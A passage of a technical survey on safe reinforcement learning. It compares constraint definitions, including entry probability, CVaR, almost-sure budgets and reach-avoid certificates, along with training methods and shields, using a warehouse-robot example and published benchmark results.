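The measured entry probability is too low whenever the robot can cross U between two samples. Here the true value is 1, but a controller that samples once per second would measure 0.3. Once the interval is short enough to catch every crossing, shortening it further does not change the measurement. A designer who cannot sample faster can enlarge U. At 1 metre per second and an interval of 0.5 seconds, a buffer 0.25 metres wide is enough, because a robot that crosses it, touches the original zone and leaves again travels at least 0.5 metres inside the enlarged zone.

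### Limits on long stays

Several other definitions try to catch long stays without forbidding short ones. They give the warehouse policies these values:

| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(N > 5) | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Mean of the worst 5% of episodes | 1 | 20 | 0.2 |
| Expected number of steps beyond 5 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Smallest budget that always holds | 1 | 50 | 1 |

The rule P(N > 5) ≤ 0.01 rejects only B, while P(N ≥ 1) ≤ 0.05 rejects only A, so neither rule is stricter. They describe different harms, and a designer who worries about both harms has to impose both rules.

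The general form of the rule is P(N ≥ k) ≤ δ. The designer can turn this into an ordinary constrained MDP by replacing the violation flag with a counter that runs from 0 to k and assigning a cost of 1 when the counter reaches k. For k = 6, this multiplies the number of states by seven. The agent then has a reason to leave U only before its sixth unsafe step.

Markov's inequality removes the need for the counter. Because N is never negative, P(N ≥ k) ≤ E[N]/k, so keeping E[N] ≤ kδ guarantees that P(N ≥ k) ≤ δ. For k = 6 and δ = 0.01, the limit is E[N] ≤ 0.06. A exceeds this limit even though it never spends more than one step in the zone.

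Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, use the variance as well. If N has mean m and variance v, Cantelli's inequality gives, for k above m:

P(N ≥ k) ≤ v / (v + (k − m)²)

| Policy | True P(N ≥ 6) | Markov bound | Cantelli bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.17 | 0 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.66 |
| C | 0 | 0.0017 | 0.0003 |

With a tolerance of 0.01, A and C pass under the Cantelli bound and B fails, which matches the true probabilities. The Cantelli bound for B is looser than Markov's because Cantelli's inequality does not use the fact that N cannot be negative. Tangri and Calliess report that their method kept agents safe more reliably than the competing methods in all three test environments.

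### The worst 5% of episodes

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, is the mean of the worst outcomes, here the worst 5% of episodes. For B, these are the 2% with 50 unsafe steps and another 3% with none, so the mean is 0.02 × 50/0.05 = 20. For C it is 0.01 × 1/0.05 = 0.2, and for A it is 1, since all its episodes are alike. The designer chooses the percentage. At 100%, CVaR is the ordinary mean, and as the percentage shrinks towards zero, CVaR approaches the number of unsafe steps in the worst possible episode.

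*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) defines CVaR both as the mean of all outcomes at or above a percentile and as the average of the percentiles beyond it. The two definitions agree for continuous costs but can differ for counts. B's 95th percentile is 0, so the first definition averages over every episode and gives 1, while the second gives 20.

If a policy enters U in at most 5% of episodes, the worst 5% contain all of its unsafe episodes, and CVaR is exactly 20 times E[N]. For such policies, a CVaR limit is equivalent to an expected-time limit one-twentieth as large. The two limits differ for policies like A, which satisfies CVaR ≤ 1 although it enters U in every episode. A limit below 1 excludes A, because every policy that enters U in at least 5% of episodes has a CVaR of at least 1.

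Training on the tail is also harder than training on the mean. In a batch of 100 episodes, only the worst five contribute to an estimate for the worst 5%. *BCPPO* (2026) notes that the noise in gradients computed from sampled tails can grow in inverse proportion to the size of the tail.

Moghimi and Ávila Pires limit the expected excess over a budget b instead, E[max(N − b, 0)]. Every episode contributes to this average, and every further unsafe step beyond b adds to it, so the agent keeps a reason to leave U after the budget is gone. With b = 0 it is the expected time. Their agent receives its running total of costs as an input, which lets it become more careful as the total approaches the budget. On the car task with a budget of 25, they compared agents over five training runs and 1,000 test episodes per run:

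| Limit during training | Running total as input | Return | Average cost | Episodes over 25 | Average cost of those episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | no | 36.7 | 19.2 | 29.2% | 48.1 |
| Average cost | yes | 36.8 | 21.1 | 32.6% | 53.6 |
| Excess, one fixed budget | yes | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 |
| Excess, many budgets | yes | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31.4 |

Giving the agent its running total did not change the tail when the limit applied to the average. Limiting the excess reduced the share of episodes over budget from about a third to under 1%, but it also reduced the return by 18%. Training with randomly chosen budgets recovered some of that return and lets the operator change the budget later without retraining. The excess never reached zero in these runs, and the training rule is designed to allow a small tolerance.

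### Budgets that hold with probability 1

An almost-sure budget requires P(N ≤ d) = 1, so episodes over the budget have probability zero. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) motivate it in *Sauté RL* with the example of aircraft, for which a 0.99 probability of landing safely may not be enough. This definition alone does not answer the objection of Chen and colleagues, because with d = 1, policy A satisfies it while entering the pedestrian zone in every episode. Only a budget below 1 forbids entry, and even policy C does not meet such a budget.

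Sauté RL adds the remaining budget z to the state. Without discounting, z starts at d and falls by 1 at every unsafe step:

z₀ = d, zₜ₊₁ = zₜ − 1[sₜ ∈ U]

As long as z is at least 0, the agent earns its normal reward. Once z is negative, it receives a large penalty at every step instead. The constraint is now part of the reward, so any standard algorithm can train the agent, and programmers can add the method as a wrapper around an existing simulator. Because z is an input to the policy, the agent can take a shortcut early in an episode but avoid it when the budget is nearly gone.

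If the penalty for exceeding the limit is infinite, any policy that exceeds it with positive probability has an infinite expected cost. If the best policy has a finite expected cost, it therefore stays within the limit with probability one, so it is also the best policy that meets the almost-sure limit.

The theorem applies only if some policy can stay within the budget with certainty. If a wheel slip can push the robot over its budget under every policy, however rarely, every policy has an infinite average penalty. Real training also needs a finite penalty, and under any finite penalty, a sufficiently rare violation is still worth the gain. Suppose a shortcut earns 4 more on average but breaks the budget in 1% of episodes. If the total penalty for each broken budget is 200, the average penalty is 2 and the robot takes the shortcut. If it is 500, the average is 5 and the robot avoids the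 shortcut.

Sootla and colleagues found that, on a task in which an agent balances a double pendulum, raising the penalty from 0 to 100 reduced the number of extreme episodes, but penalties of 10,000 and 100,000 produced more of them. The researchers attribute this increase to numerical problems. Agents with average limits learned to favour the task from some starting positions and safety from others, so they met the limit on average, but their episodes were very uneven. Agents using Sauté RL performed best overall.

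On a simpler pendulum task, no test episode exceeded the budget with Sauté RL, while some did with CPO and the Lagrangian methods. In Safety Gym, a few Sauté RL episodes exceeded the budget, while CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian exceeded it regularly but did better on the task on average. A CVaR limit meant to approximate the almost-sure one was competitive in Safety Gym but failed on a robot-arm task. The team tested each policy on 100 episodes in most experiments. A policy that exceeds its budget once in 1,000 episodes would pass such a test about 90% of the time, so passing does not establish that a policy stays within budget with probability 1.

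Sauté RL does not prevent violations during training. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) presents a method that reduces them by changing the starting budget during training, with either a feedback controller or a second learning algorithm. Later theory covers budgets that must be met at every step with probability 1. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) credits McMahan and Zhu with algorithms for these budgets and proofs that some versions of the problem are computationally hard.

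### Remaining budgets and expected limits

*Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) shows why using the remaining budget fails for an expected-time limit when outcomes are random. Suppose the robot has a budget of 0.25 expected unsafe steps and considers a shortcut that leads into the pedestrian zone with probability 0.2. Getting out of the zone takes at least one step. The shortcut's minimum expected number of unsafe steps is therefore 0.2, which is within the budget. But if the robot lands in the zone, its budget is still 0.25 and at least one unsafe step is now certain, so no action is permissible.

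They repair this by carrying over only the slack. Let V(s) be the lowest expected future cost from state s, and Q(s, a) the lowest expected cost after taking action a there. Without discounting, the new budget is:

V(s′) + (old budget − Q(s, a))

The slack in the example is 0.25 − 0.2 = 0.05. The new budget is 1.05 if the robot lands in the zone and 0.05 if it does not. The average is 0.2 × 1.05 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.25, as before. Any policy that chooses only actions within its current budget meets the expected limit, but the rule may exclude other policies that would also meet it.

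Sauté RL reduces a robot's remaining budget when it strays into the unsafe zone, whereas Brahmanage and Kumar's method increases it, because the limit applies only to the average over episodes. Brahmanage and Kumar trained agents from recorded data on 38 benchmark tasks. The average cost was between 57% and 81% of the limit in each of the three groups of tasks.

### Budgets for language models

*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh et al., 2025) applies the almost-sure budget to text. Its method, InferenceGuard, leaves the language model unchanged. The state consists of the prompt, the answer so far and the remaining budget. A separate model scores the harmfulness of the text as it is generated. InferenceGuard samples several continuations at a time, predicts which will stay within the budget, and keeps the most helpful of these.

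The accompanying theorem guarantees safety with probability 1. In tests with a budget of 10, 91.04% of answers stayed within budget when the underlying model was Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, and 100% did when it was Beaver-7B-v3, which had been safety-trained. The 9% of failures are consistent with the theorem because it concerns the optimal policy under an infinite penalty, whereas the program chooses among a limited number of samples with an imperfect predictor. If every sampled continuation is harmful, the program will return a harmful one. "Safe" also means only that the scoring model gives a low enough total.

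Much of the newer work still limits averages. *Safety as a Budget* (2026) trains models that read both images and text. It caps the average probability of helping with a harmful request and, separately, the average probability of refusing a harmless one. A model could meet a 5% cap by reliably helping with one harmful request in twenty and refusing the rest. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) points out the same issue for agents that must keep to a user's spending limit, since a limit on expected cost does not directly express the requirement to comply on each request.

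### Turning a total into per-step limits

The survey by Wachi and colleagues makes a stronger claim about budgets, which is incorrect for thresholds that the designer fixes in advance. It states that a limit on the total cost of an episode can be converted into a separate limit for each step, both for expected costs and for budgets that hold with probability 1. Under the survey's definition, the converted limits must accept exactly the same policies as the original. Such a conversion would be useful because per-step limits are easier to enforce.

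For example, suppose a robot passes two crossings, and at each it can cut through the pedestrian zone for one step or go around. It cuts through with probability p₁ at the first crossing and p₂ at the second, and its state at the second contains no record of what it did at the first. An expected-time limit of 1 requires p₁ + p₂ ≤ 1. Per-step limits meant to allow the same policies would require p₁ ≤ ξ₁ and p₂ ≤ ξ₂, where ξ₁ and ξ₂ are fixed. A robot that always cuts through at the first crossing and never at the second meets the expected-time limit, so ξ₁ must be 1. A robot that does the reverse also meets it, so ξ₂ must be 1. But then the per-step limits also allow a robot to cut through both times, which takes two unsafe steps and exceeds the expected-time limit. A different cost function would not help, because each per-step limit would still involve only one of the two probabilities.

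The proof in the survey avoids this by setting each threshold to the expected remaining budget under the policy in question. At the second crossing, the threshold is 0 for a robot that always cut through at the first and 1 for a robot that never did. The resulting inequalities are true, but they restate the original limit, and nobody can write down the thresholds before knowing the policy.

For budgets that hold with probability 1, the threshold is the actual remaining budget, which depends on the episode's history. The conversion works if the state includes that budget, as in Sauté RL. The team's 2023 paper handles this point more carefully by assuming that the agent learns each step's threshold only on reaching that step, and by placing limits on expected total cost outside its framework.

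The survey recommends per-step methods as promising because their limits are easier to handle. But a designer who uses fixed thresholds to guarantee an expected-time limit has to accept a stricter rule, as with the planners that split a risk tolerance between steps.

### The longest unsafe run

None of these measures reflects whether unsafe steps are consecutive or spread out, which matters for the hot surface because skin can cool between brief touches. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker) computes the longest-run measure by dividing the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps in each episode by the episode's length, taking the highest value in each batch of training episodes, and averaging over batches. The experiments keep only the worst tenth of the batches to focus on the most dangerous behaviour.

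One study tested five algorithms on three Safety-Gymnasium tasks and a small task called Circle2D, in which an agent tries to get close to the centre of a forbidden circle. On the hardest level of Circle2D, CPO and WCSAC, an algorithm that limits CVaR, looked equally safe when measured by the share of all training steps spent in unsafe states, which was 11% for both. But in the last third of training, the longest runs of consecutive unsafe steps in the worst batches averaged 20% of an episode for CPO and 50% for WCSAC.

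The measure depends on batch size, because the maximum over many episodes tends to be higher than the maximum over one. If policy B's 50 steps are consecutive, its value is 0.01 for batches of one episode and about 0.09 for batches of ten, before any selection of the worst batches. CPO had batches of ten and WCSAC had batches of one, so this effect worked against CPO, and CPO's advantage is probably real.

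On a Safety-Gymnasium task with a circular course, TRPO-Lagrangian had a lower share of unsafe steps than SAC-Lag, another Lagrangian method (17% against 33%), but much longer runs (0.58 against 0.21 in the last third). This comparison is less secure because TRPO-Lagrangian's batches contained 20 episodes and SAC-Lag's only one, which may explain part of the gap.

Dividing the total cost by the length of the episode corrects for differences in how long episodes last. For example, in a task where a one-legged robot must hop without going too fast, episodes end when the robot falls. Early in training, TRPO-Lagrangian had a lower total cost than a rival method partly because its episodes were shorter. But the division also makes ten steps spent among pedestrians count for a tenth as much in an episode of 1,000 steps as in one of 100, although the pedestrians are in the same danger.

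A policy can also have a short longest run and still spend many steps in unsafe states overall. On three of the four Circle2D levels, TRPO-Lagrangian had the shortest runs in the last third of training because it had learned to drive quickly straight through the forbidden circle. It ended with about nine unsafe steps per episode, against a limit of five. A limit on the longest run would also allow large totals. If the limit were nine steps, a robot could repeatedly spend nine steps in the pedestrian zone and one step outside it, which would put it in the zone 90% of the time. Adding an expected-time limit would rule this out.

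## Training under a limit on the entry probability

Policy-gradient methods train under an entry-probability limit by estimating how a change in the policy's weights alters the probability that an episode never enters an unsafe state. They need many sampled episodes for this estimate because each one shows only whether the agent entered such a state. Shields avoid the estimate by restricting the agent's actions so that the limit holds whatever the agent has learned. A critic can also learn a certificate, which is a lower bound on the probability of staying safe, instead of learning the probability itself.

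### The gradient of the probability of staying safe

Let θ be the policy's weights and ∇ the gradient with respect to them. The probability of a clean episode is the sum of p(τ) over all clean trajectories τ, where p(τ) is the product of starting, policy and transition probabilities. Since ∇p = p · ∇log p, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum in which only the policy's terms depend on θ,

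∇P(N = 0) = E[ 1[N = 0] · Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) ], for t from 0 to T − 1

The sum stops at T − 1 because the last action affects no state within the horizon. Moving the policy's parameters in the direction ∇log π(a | s) makes action a more likely in state s. The formula does not include the transition probabilities, so the agent can estimate the gradient from episodes alone. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain believe their paper *Policy Gradients for Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) was the first to give an explicit formula of this kind. Earlier methods used a bound on the probability or an approximate gradient.

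In an ordinary policy gradient, the weight of each action is the sum of the rewards that follow it. Here every action in an episode has the same weight, which is 1 if the episode never entered an unsafe state and 0 otherwise. The algorithm therefore makes every action in a safe episode more likely and does nothing after an unsafe one. If an untrained robot enters the pedestrian zone in 99% of its episodes, it learns about safety from only 1% of them.

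A different weighting can make the algorithm learn from the unsafe episodes instead of the clean ones. Mestres and colleagues prove a general version of the formula in which the algorithm may subtract from each action's weight any number that depends only on what happened before the action. This leaves the average gradient estimate unchanged, because ∇log π averages to zero in every state. If the algorithm subtracts 1 until the first entry and nothing afterwards, clean episodes contribute nothing, and each unsafe episode makes the actions before the entry less likely. An ordinary policy gradient gives the same estimator for the violation-flag cost.

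### A critic for the rest of the episode

Chen and colleagues later replaced the outcome of the episode with a prediction:

∇P(N = 0) = E[ Σₜ Cₜ · Q(sₜ, aₜ) · ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

Cₜ is 1 if every state up to step t was safe and 0 otherwise. A critic learns Q(s, a), the probability of staying safe from the next step to the horizon after taking action a in state s. An episode that first enters an unsafe state at step 60 contributes 60 terms to this estimate, whereas the plain estimator gives zero for that episode.

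A robot that makes a single decision illustrates the difference. It takes a shortcut with probability 0.1 and a detour otherwise. The shortcut leads into the pedestrian zone with probability 0.5 and the detour never does, so 95% of episodes avoid the zone. The policy has one weight, and raising it makes the shortcut more likely. ∇log π is 0.9 for the shortcut and −0.1 for the detour. The table gives each estimator's contribution, assuming an exact critic.

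| Episode | Probability | Clean episodes only | Unsafe episodes only | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut, stays out of the zone | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Shortcut, enters the zone | 0.05 | 0 | −0.9 | 0.45 |
| Detour | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Average | | −0.045 | −0.045 | −0.045 |
| Standard deviation | | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.16 |

The plain estimator strongly reinforces the shortcut whenever the robot is lucky, and gives the right result only because detours are common. The critic gives the shortcut the same credit whether or not the robot was lucky. Chen and colleagues prove that the critic's weights, summed over an episode, vary less than the plain estimator's. They call the extension of this result to the gradient itself an intuition, since the proof leaves out ∇log π.

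After each episode, the penalty λ falls by ηδ if the episode was safe and rises by η(1 − δ) if it was unsafe, where η is the step size. At δ = 0.05, one unsafe episode raises λ as much as 19 safe ones lower it. Chen and colleagues prove that the policies produced during training meet the limit on average over the rounds, provided that each round finds nearly the best policy for the current λ, but their experiments take only one gradient step per round. The theorem also does not cover the last policy, which is the one an engineer would install.

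### How well the gradient works

Chen and colleagues first tested the method on a point moving through a square with five obstacles. The policy had to reach a goal and avoid the obstacles in 95% of episodes. During 250,000 training episodes, the safety rate settled at the required 95% with both estimators, but the critic version reached that level faster and varied less between runs. Its critic was a two-parameter function of the distance to the nearest obstacle. In a separate comparison with fixed penalties, policies trained with the probability form generally received more reward than those trained with the time-based form at the same level of safety.

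Next they trained a simulated lunar lander to keep its speed below 0.9 throughout each landing, again with a target of 95%. They tested each policy on 200 episodes and averaged the results over ten training runs.

| Training | Clean episodes |
|---|---|
| No limit | 84.3% |
| Time-based limit | 89.0% |
| Probability limit, plain estimator | 93.3% |
| Probability limit, critic | 95.3% |

The critic version also earned nearly as much as the unconstrained lander. Training under the time-based limit gave 89.0% clean episodes. Any policy that meets the stand-in E[N] ≤ 0.05 has at least 95%, so either the training missed that limit or the actual limit was looser than the stand-in. The table therefore compares two training procedures more than two definitions.

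The third test used two Safety Gym tasks. The baselines were DDPG (an algorithm for continuous actions) and a version of DDPG with an adjustable λ on the time-based cost. The figures after ± are standard deviations.

| Training | Point robot: return | Safety | Car: return | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, no limit | 14.8 ± 5.2 | 80.6% | 17.7 ± 2.9 | 79.9% |
| DDPG with λ, time-based | 5.6 ± 5.9 | 89.4% | 7.9 ± 7.4 | 89.4% |
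| Probability limit, critic | 6.8 ± 6.1 | 94.3% | 14.6 ± 2.3 | 99.1% |

On the car task, the probability form had almost twice the return and was safer. On the point task, the difference in return was small compared with the spread between runs.

Two of the same researchers soon published much less favourable results. In *Generalized Constraint for Probabilistic Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and Paternain (2024) write that the gradient estimate varies so much over long horizons that it sometimes prevents learning altogether. They propose giving the safety bonus λ at each step where all the states in a window of recent steps were safe. A one-step window gives the time-based form, and a window as long as the episode gives the probability form. They used six-step windows and trained on six tasks with 200-step episodes, aiming for 95% clean episodes. Each cell gives the return and the share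 of clean episodes at the end of training.

| Task | One step | Whole episode | Six steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, run | 374, 60% | 3, 61% | 380, 87% |
| Ball, circle | 103, 63% | 18, 81% | 143, 84% |
| Ball, reach goals | 0.93, 66% | −0.66, 76% | 1.48, 80% |
| Car, run | 241, 56% | 71, 87% | 230, 88% |
| Car, circle | 55, 75% | 27, 96% | 64, 82% |
| Car, reach goals | 1.18, 89% | 0.01, 97% | 1.69, 88% |

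Only two policies reached the 95% target, both trained with the whole-episode signal, but that signal lost most of the return on every task. The six-step windows gave the best compromise, though all six policies trained with them missed the target.

Chen and Paternain present the limit on unsafe windows as a constraint between the other two. It is intermediate in form, but it can be stricter than both. They prove that keeping the expected number of unsafe windows at or below δ also keeps the entry probability at or below δ. But a single unsafe step in the middle of an episode makes six windows unsafe. The warehouse robot's policy C, which enters the zone for one step in 1% of episodes, would have 0.06 expected unsafe windows and fail a limit of 0.05, even though its expected time in the zone is only 0.01 steps. The training program avoids this problem because it adjusts λ according to the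 share of clean episodes and uses the windows only to shape the reward.

### A shield that lets the agent allocate risk

A gradient method meets the limit, at best, by the end of training. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues wanted the agent to meet it from the first episode. Their method requires advance knowledge of the safety dynamics, the part of the transition probabilities that affects whether the agent enters U.

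The first step is to compute β(s), the lowest entry probability that any policy can achieve from state s:

β(s) = 1 on U, and otherwise β(s) = minₐ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · β(s′)

The guarantee holds only if β is an upper bound, so the method uses interval iteration to compute it. The method also requires every state s to have an action for which the average β over the next states is at most β(s). This ensures that the agent never reaches a state in which all its choices break the rules below.

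The shield then adds a number q to the state, the safety level. This is the entry probability that the agent may still incur from here on, and it starts at the tolerance δ. At every step the agent chooses an action a and also a new level q′(s′) for each possible next state, subject to two rules:

- q′(s′) is at least β(s′) for every next state s′
- the average Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · q′(s′) is at most q

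If no single action satisfies the second rule, the agent can randomise between two actions.

Any policy that follows these rules has an entry probability of at most q from the state (s, q). The bound holds over zero steps because the level in U has to be 1. If it holds over k steps, then over k + 1 steps the entry probability is at most the average of the new levels, which is at most q. Letting k grow extends the bound to an infinite horizon. The proof doesn't depend on what the agent has learned, so even an untrained network meets the limit.

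For example, suppose the robot has a tolerance of 0.05 and comes to a quiet junction or a busy one with equal probability. At either junction it can take a detour for a reward of 6 or cross for a reward of 10. Crossing leads into the pedestrian zone with probability 0.1 at the quiet junction and 0.3 at the busy one.

| Level at the quiet junction | Level at the busy junction | Crosses when quiet | Crosses when busy | Return |
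|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 50% of the time | 17% of the time | 7.33 |
| 0.10 | 0 | always | never | 8 |

Both rows use the full tolerance, but the second allocates it where a crossing carries the least risk. The slack rule of Brahmanage and Kumar would set both levels to 0.05 here. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues let the agent learn the allocation. They prove that with the exact β, the best policy inside the shield is also the best among all policies that meet the limit. With an approximate β, the loss shrinks to zero as the approximation improves, provided some policy keeps the entry probability strictly below δ.

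They trained PPO inside the shield on six small environments:

| Environment | Unsafe event | States | Steps per episode | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | more than 20 uses of the fast download | 462 | 40 | 0.001 |
| Colour bomb, version 1 | stepping on a bomb | 81 | 100 | 0.05 |
| Colour bomb, version 2 | the same, with goals that move at random | 900 | 250 | 0.05 |
| Bridge crossing, version 1 | falling into lava | 400 | 600 | 0.01 |
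| Bridge crossing, version 2 | the same, on another map | 400 | 600 | 0.01 |
| Pacman | meeting the ghost | over 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.01 |

In the colour-bomb and bridge environments, the agent sometimes slips in a random direction. The streaming environment limits the number of fast downloads. The state includes the number so far, so exceeding the limit means entering an unsafe state. For Pacman, the computation of β ignores the coins because they affect only the reward.

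The shielded agent met the limit throughout training in all six environments, and its return reached or nearly reached the maximum of 1 in the four colour-bomb and bridge environments. It learned more slowly than plain PPO on the bridge maps, where the direct route runs beside the lava. PPO-Lagrangian and CPO appeared to learn the constraint, but neither optimised the reward in every environment. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues suggest that such methods converge slowly when the limit is very restrictive. The comparison also favours the shielded agent because it started with a map of the hazards, while the other two had to discover them by entering them.

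### Shields that learn the safety dynamics

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026), by two members of the same team, removes the requirement of a known map. It simultaneously trains a task policy to maximise reward and a backup policy to minimise the probability of ever entering U. When the task policy proposes an action, the shield computes the probability of entering U if the agent takes that action and then follows the backup policy. If this probability is below a threshold εₜ, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise, the backup policy acts. The thresholds add up to at most δ over the episode, for instance δ/100 at each of 100 steps.

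The theorem behind this method states that the entry probability is at most δ if the backup policy's own risk at the start is also below δ. This bound can fail because the two risks can add up. Suppose δ = 0.05, the robot has an unavoidable 4.5% chance of entering U at the first step, and each of the next 99 steps offers a profitable action with a risk of 0.00049. The shield permits all of these actions because their risk is below the threshold of 0.0005, and the total entry probability is about 9%. An easy fix is to make the thresholds add up to δ minus the backup policy's initial risk. The original and corrected versions agree if the robot has a perfectly safe option at the start.

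When the transition probabilities are unknown, the shield estimates them from visit counts, or learns the risk over the next H steps directly with a critic. Goodall and Belardinelli prove a guarantee for the first method once the agent has tried every action in every state on the order of

(H/ε′)² · |S| · log(|A||S|/p)

times, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, ε′ is a margin below εₜ, and p is the permitted probability of failure. For 400 states, H = 10 and ε′ = 0.0005, the first two factors alone come to 160 billion visits per action and state. The agent may also enter U while it collects them. The guarantee shows that the method is sound in the limit, but it cannot explain why the shield works after a few thousand episodes.

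In practice it did work. On a set of small environments with ten training runs each, the shields that learned their dynamics reached the required safety almost everywhere, and mostly fell short where the number of states was large. With known dynamics, Goodall and Belardinelli also compared their shield with the earlier one:

| Environment | Required safety | Threshold shield: return, safety | Allocating shield: return, safety |
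|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 0.96 | −21.4, 0.951 | −26.0, 0.990 |
| Bridge crossing | 0.95 | 1.000, 1.000 | 0.933, 0.978 |
| Colour bomb, version 2 | 0.99 | 26.3, 0.997 | 19.0, 0.985 |
| Small Pacman | 0.99 | 0.995, 0.997 | 0.966, 0.993 |

The two values below the requirement are within the reported margins of error. Agents earned more reward with the threshold shield in all four environments, although only the allocating shield is proven to allow an optimal policy. With the allocating shield, the agent must choose a level for every possible next state. This gives it a much larger set of actions to explore, and it apparently does not find the best allocation in the time available.

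For larger problems, they combined the method with DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment and plans inside it. In the Atari game Seaquest, one requirement was that the submarine surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. The agent earned more reward than the baselines and rarely violated the requirements. With DreamerV3, safety depends on the accuracy of a learned neural model, so the counting guarantee no longer applies.

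### Certificates for the reach-avoid probability

Pan and colleagues treat the reach-avoid probability much like an ordinary value function. They call any function that never exceeds this probability a certificate. The simplest certificate comes from adding a discount to the recursion for w, so that w is 1 on G, 0 on U, and γ · E[w(s′)] elsewhere. Far from the target, this gives a learning algorithm very little signal, because every value stays at zero until the agent first happens to reach G.

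Their alternative uses two signals, with a constant M:

- h(s) is M on U and −M elsewhere
- g(s) is −M on G and positive elsewhere, for example larger at a greater distance from G

The new recursion clamps the discounted average between them:

V(s) = max{ h(s), min{ g(s), γ · E[V(s′)] } }

The update sets V to −M on G and to M on U, provided that g does not exceed M on U. Everywhere else, V is the smaller of g(s) and the discounted average of the next values. The update is a contraction, so it has a single fixed point. Pan and colleagues prove that wherever V is negative, the reach-avoid probability is at least −V/M. The cap at g affects only states with positive values, from which failure outweighs success. In those states, it gives the critic some information about distance even before the agent has learned to succeed.

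The five-state warehouse shows how tight the bound is. With M = 1 and γ = 0.99, V is −1 at the dock, 1 in the zone and 0 in the charging bay. At the crossing, V is 0.99 × (0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 1) = −0.594, and in the aisle it is 0.99 × 0.9 × (−0.594) = −0.529.

| State | True reach-avoid probability | Simple certificate | Clamped certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| Aisle | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.53 |

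Discounting has little effect over two steps. The clamped bound is loose because an entry into U counts as −1 instead of 0, so each failure also cancels a success.

On long routes discounting shrinks the bound much further, since late arrivals count for less. To correct for this, Pan and colleagues divide the certificate by the compensation factor:

φ(s) = E[γᵀ | the agent reaches G without entering U]

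where T is the arrival time. A separate network learns φ from successful episodes, with γ raised to the number of remaining steps as the target for each visited state. From the aisle φ is 0.98, so the corrected value is 0.54, still well below 0.72, because φ does nothing about the double-counted failures.

They describe the corrected value as an estimate, not a certified bound. With exact values, it would still be a lower bound. The positive part of −V/M is at most the expected value of γᵀ counted over successful episodes only, which equals φ times the reach-avoid probability, so dividing by φ gives at most that probability. Errors in the learned networks can break the bound. For example, if the network underestimates φ by half, the corrected value doubles.

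The training algorithm, built on PPO, uses the estimate to decide which states can meet the threshold. There it lowers the cost and raises the reach-avoid value together, and removes the conflicting part of each gradient when the two point in opposing directions. Pan and colleagues tested it with a threshold of 0.5 on three deterministic tasks and two stochastic ones, a hopping robot and a running robot in the physics simulator MuJoCo with 10% random noise on their actions. The share of episodes that reached the target depended strongly on the recursion, even with the compensation factor in both cases:

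| Task | Simple recursion | Clamped recursion |
|---|---|---|
| Running robot (HalfCheetah) | 44% | 80% |
| Hopping robot | 32% | 94% |
| Point robot | 45% | 78% |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 47% | 88% |

The simple recursion gives the tighter bound in the warehouse example but trained much worse policies, because a bound is of little use to an agent that has not yet found the target. On both stochastic tasks, the clamped version also had lower total cost and a higher success rate than all the baselines. With the same amount of training, RC-PPO, an earlier reach-avoid method for deterministic systems, reached the target in 62% of episodes on the point task and 74% on the aircraft task. The methods that limit the remaining budget or CVaR did badly because the cost arises at every step and they became too cautious to reach the target.

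With the threshold set to 0, the hopping robot hardly moved. Between 0.1 and 0.7, it usually reached the target at a moderate cost. Above 0.7, the cost rose sharply and the robot reached the target only slightly more often. The threshold therefore behaves partly as a tuning parameter, and an engineer who sets it to 0.5 still has to test the robot to learn its true success rate.

### Training on time, testing on entries

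Mestres and colleagues tried these ideas on real hardware, a Unitree G1 humanoid and a small Crazyflie drone. Their theory covers the entry probability directly, but using it in training "tends to stall learning", which they attribute to the sparse signal. They trained on a time-based substitute instead.

This stand-in gives each unsafe step a penalty of 1 − δ/(T + 1) and each safe step a credit of up to δ/(T + 1), which shrinks to zero at the boundary of the safe region. For 500 steps and δ = 0.05, the full credit is about 0.0001 per step, so one unsafe step cancels the full credit from about 20 fully safe episodes. Because the credit shrinks near the boundary, the robot gets a warning before a violation happens.

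Their method has no multiplier λ. Let V be the amount by which the policy exceeds the limit, negative if it complies. Each update takes the direction ξ closest to the one that raises the reward fastest, subject to

αV + ∇V · ξ + (β/2) · |ξ|² ≤ 0

where α and β are positive constants. A policy that complies may move towards the limit, but more slowly the closer it gets, and one that exceeds the limit has to come back. With enough episodes per update and unbiased estimates, a policy that starts out safe stays close to safe throughout training with high probability. The experiments did not meet all the conditions, including the required number of episodes.

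The humanoid learned three skills in simulation, with five training runs each. When walking, it had to keep its base at least 0.67 metres high, its tilt within set angles and its centre of pressure inside the area supported by its feet. When squatting, it had to keep its base above 0.4 metres, and when crawling, it had to keep its base and head below 0.2 metres. The drone flew to targets that changed every five seconds, among obstacles, some of which flew towards it.

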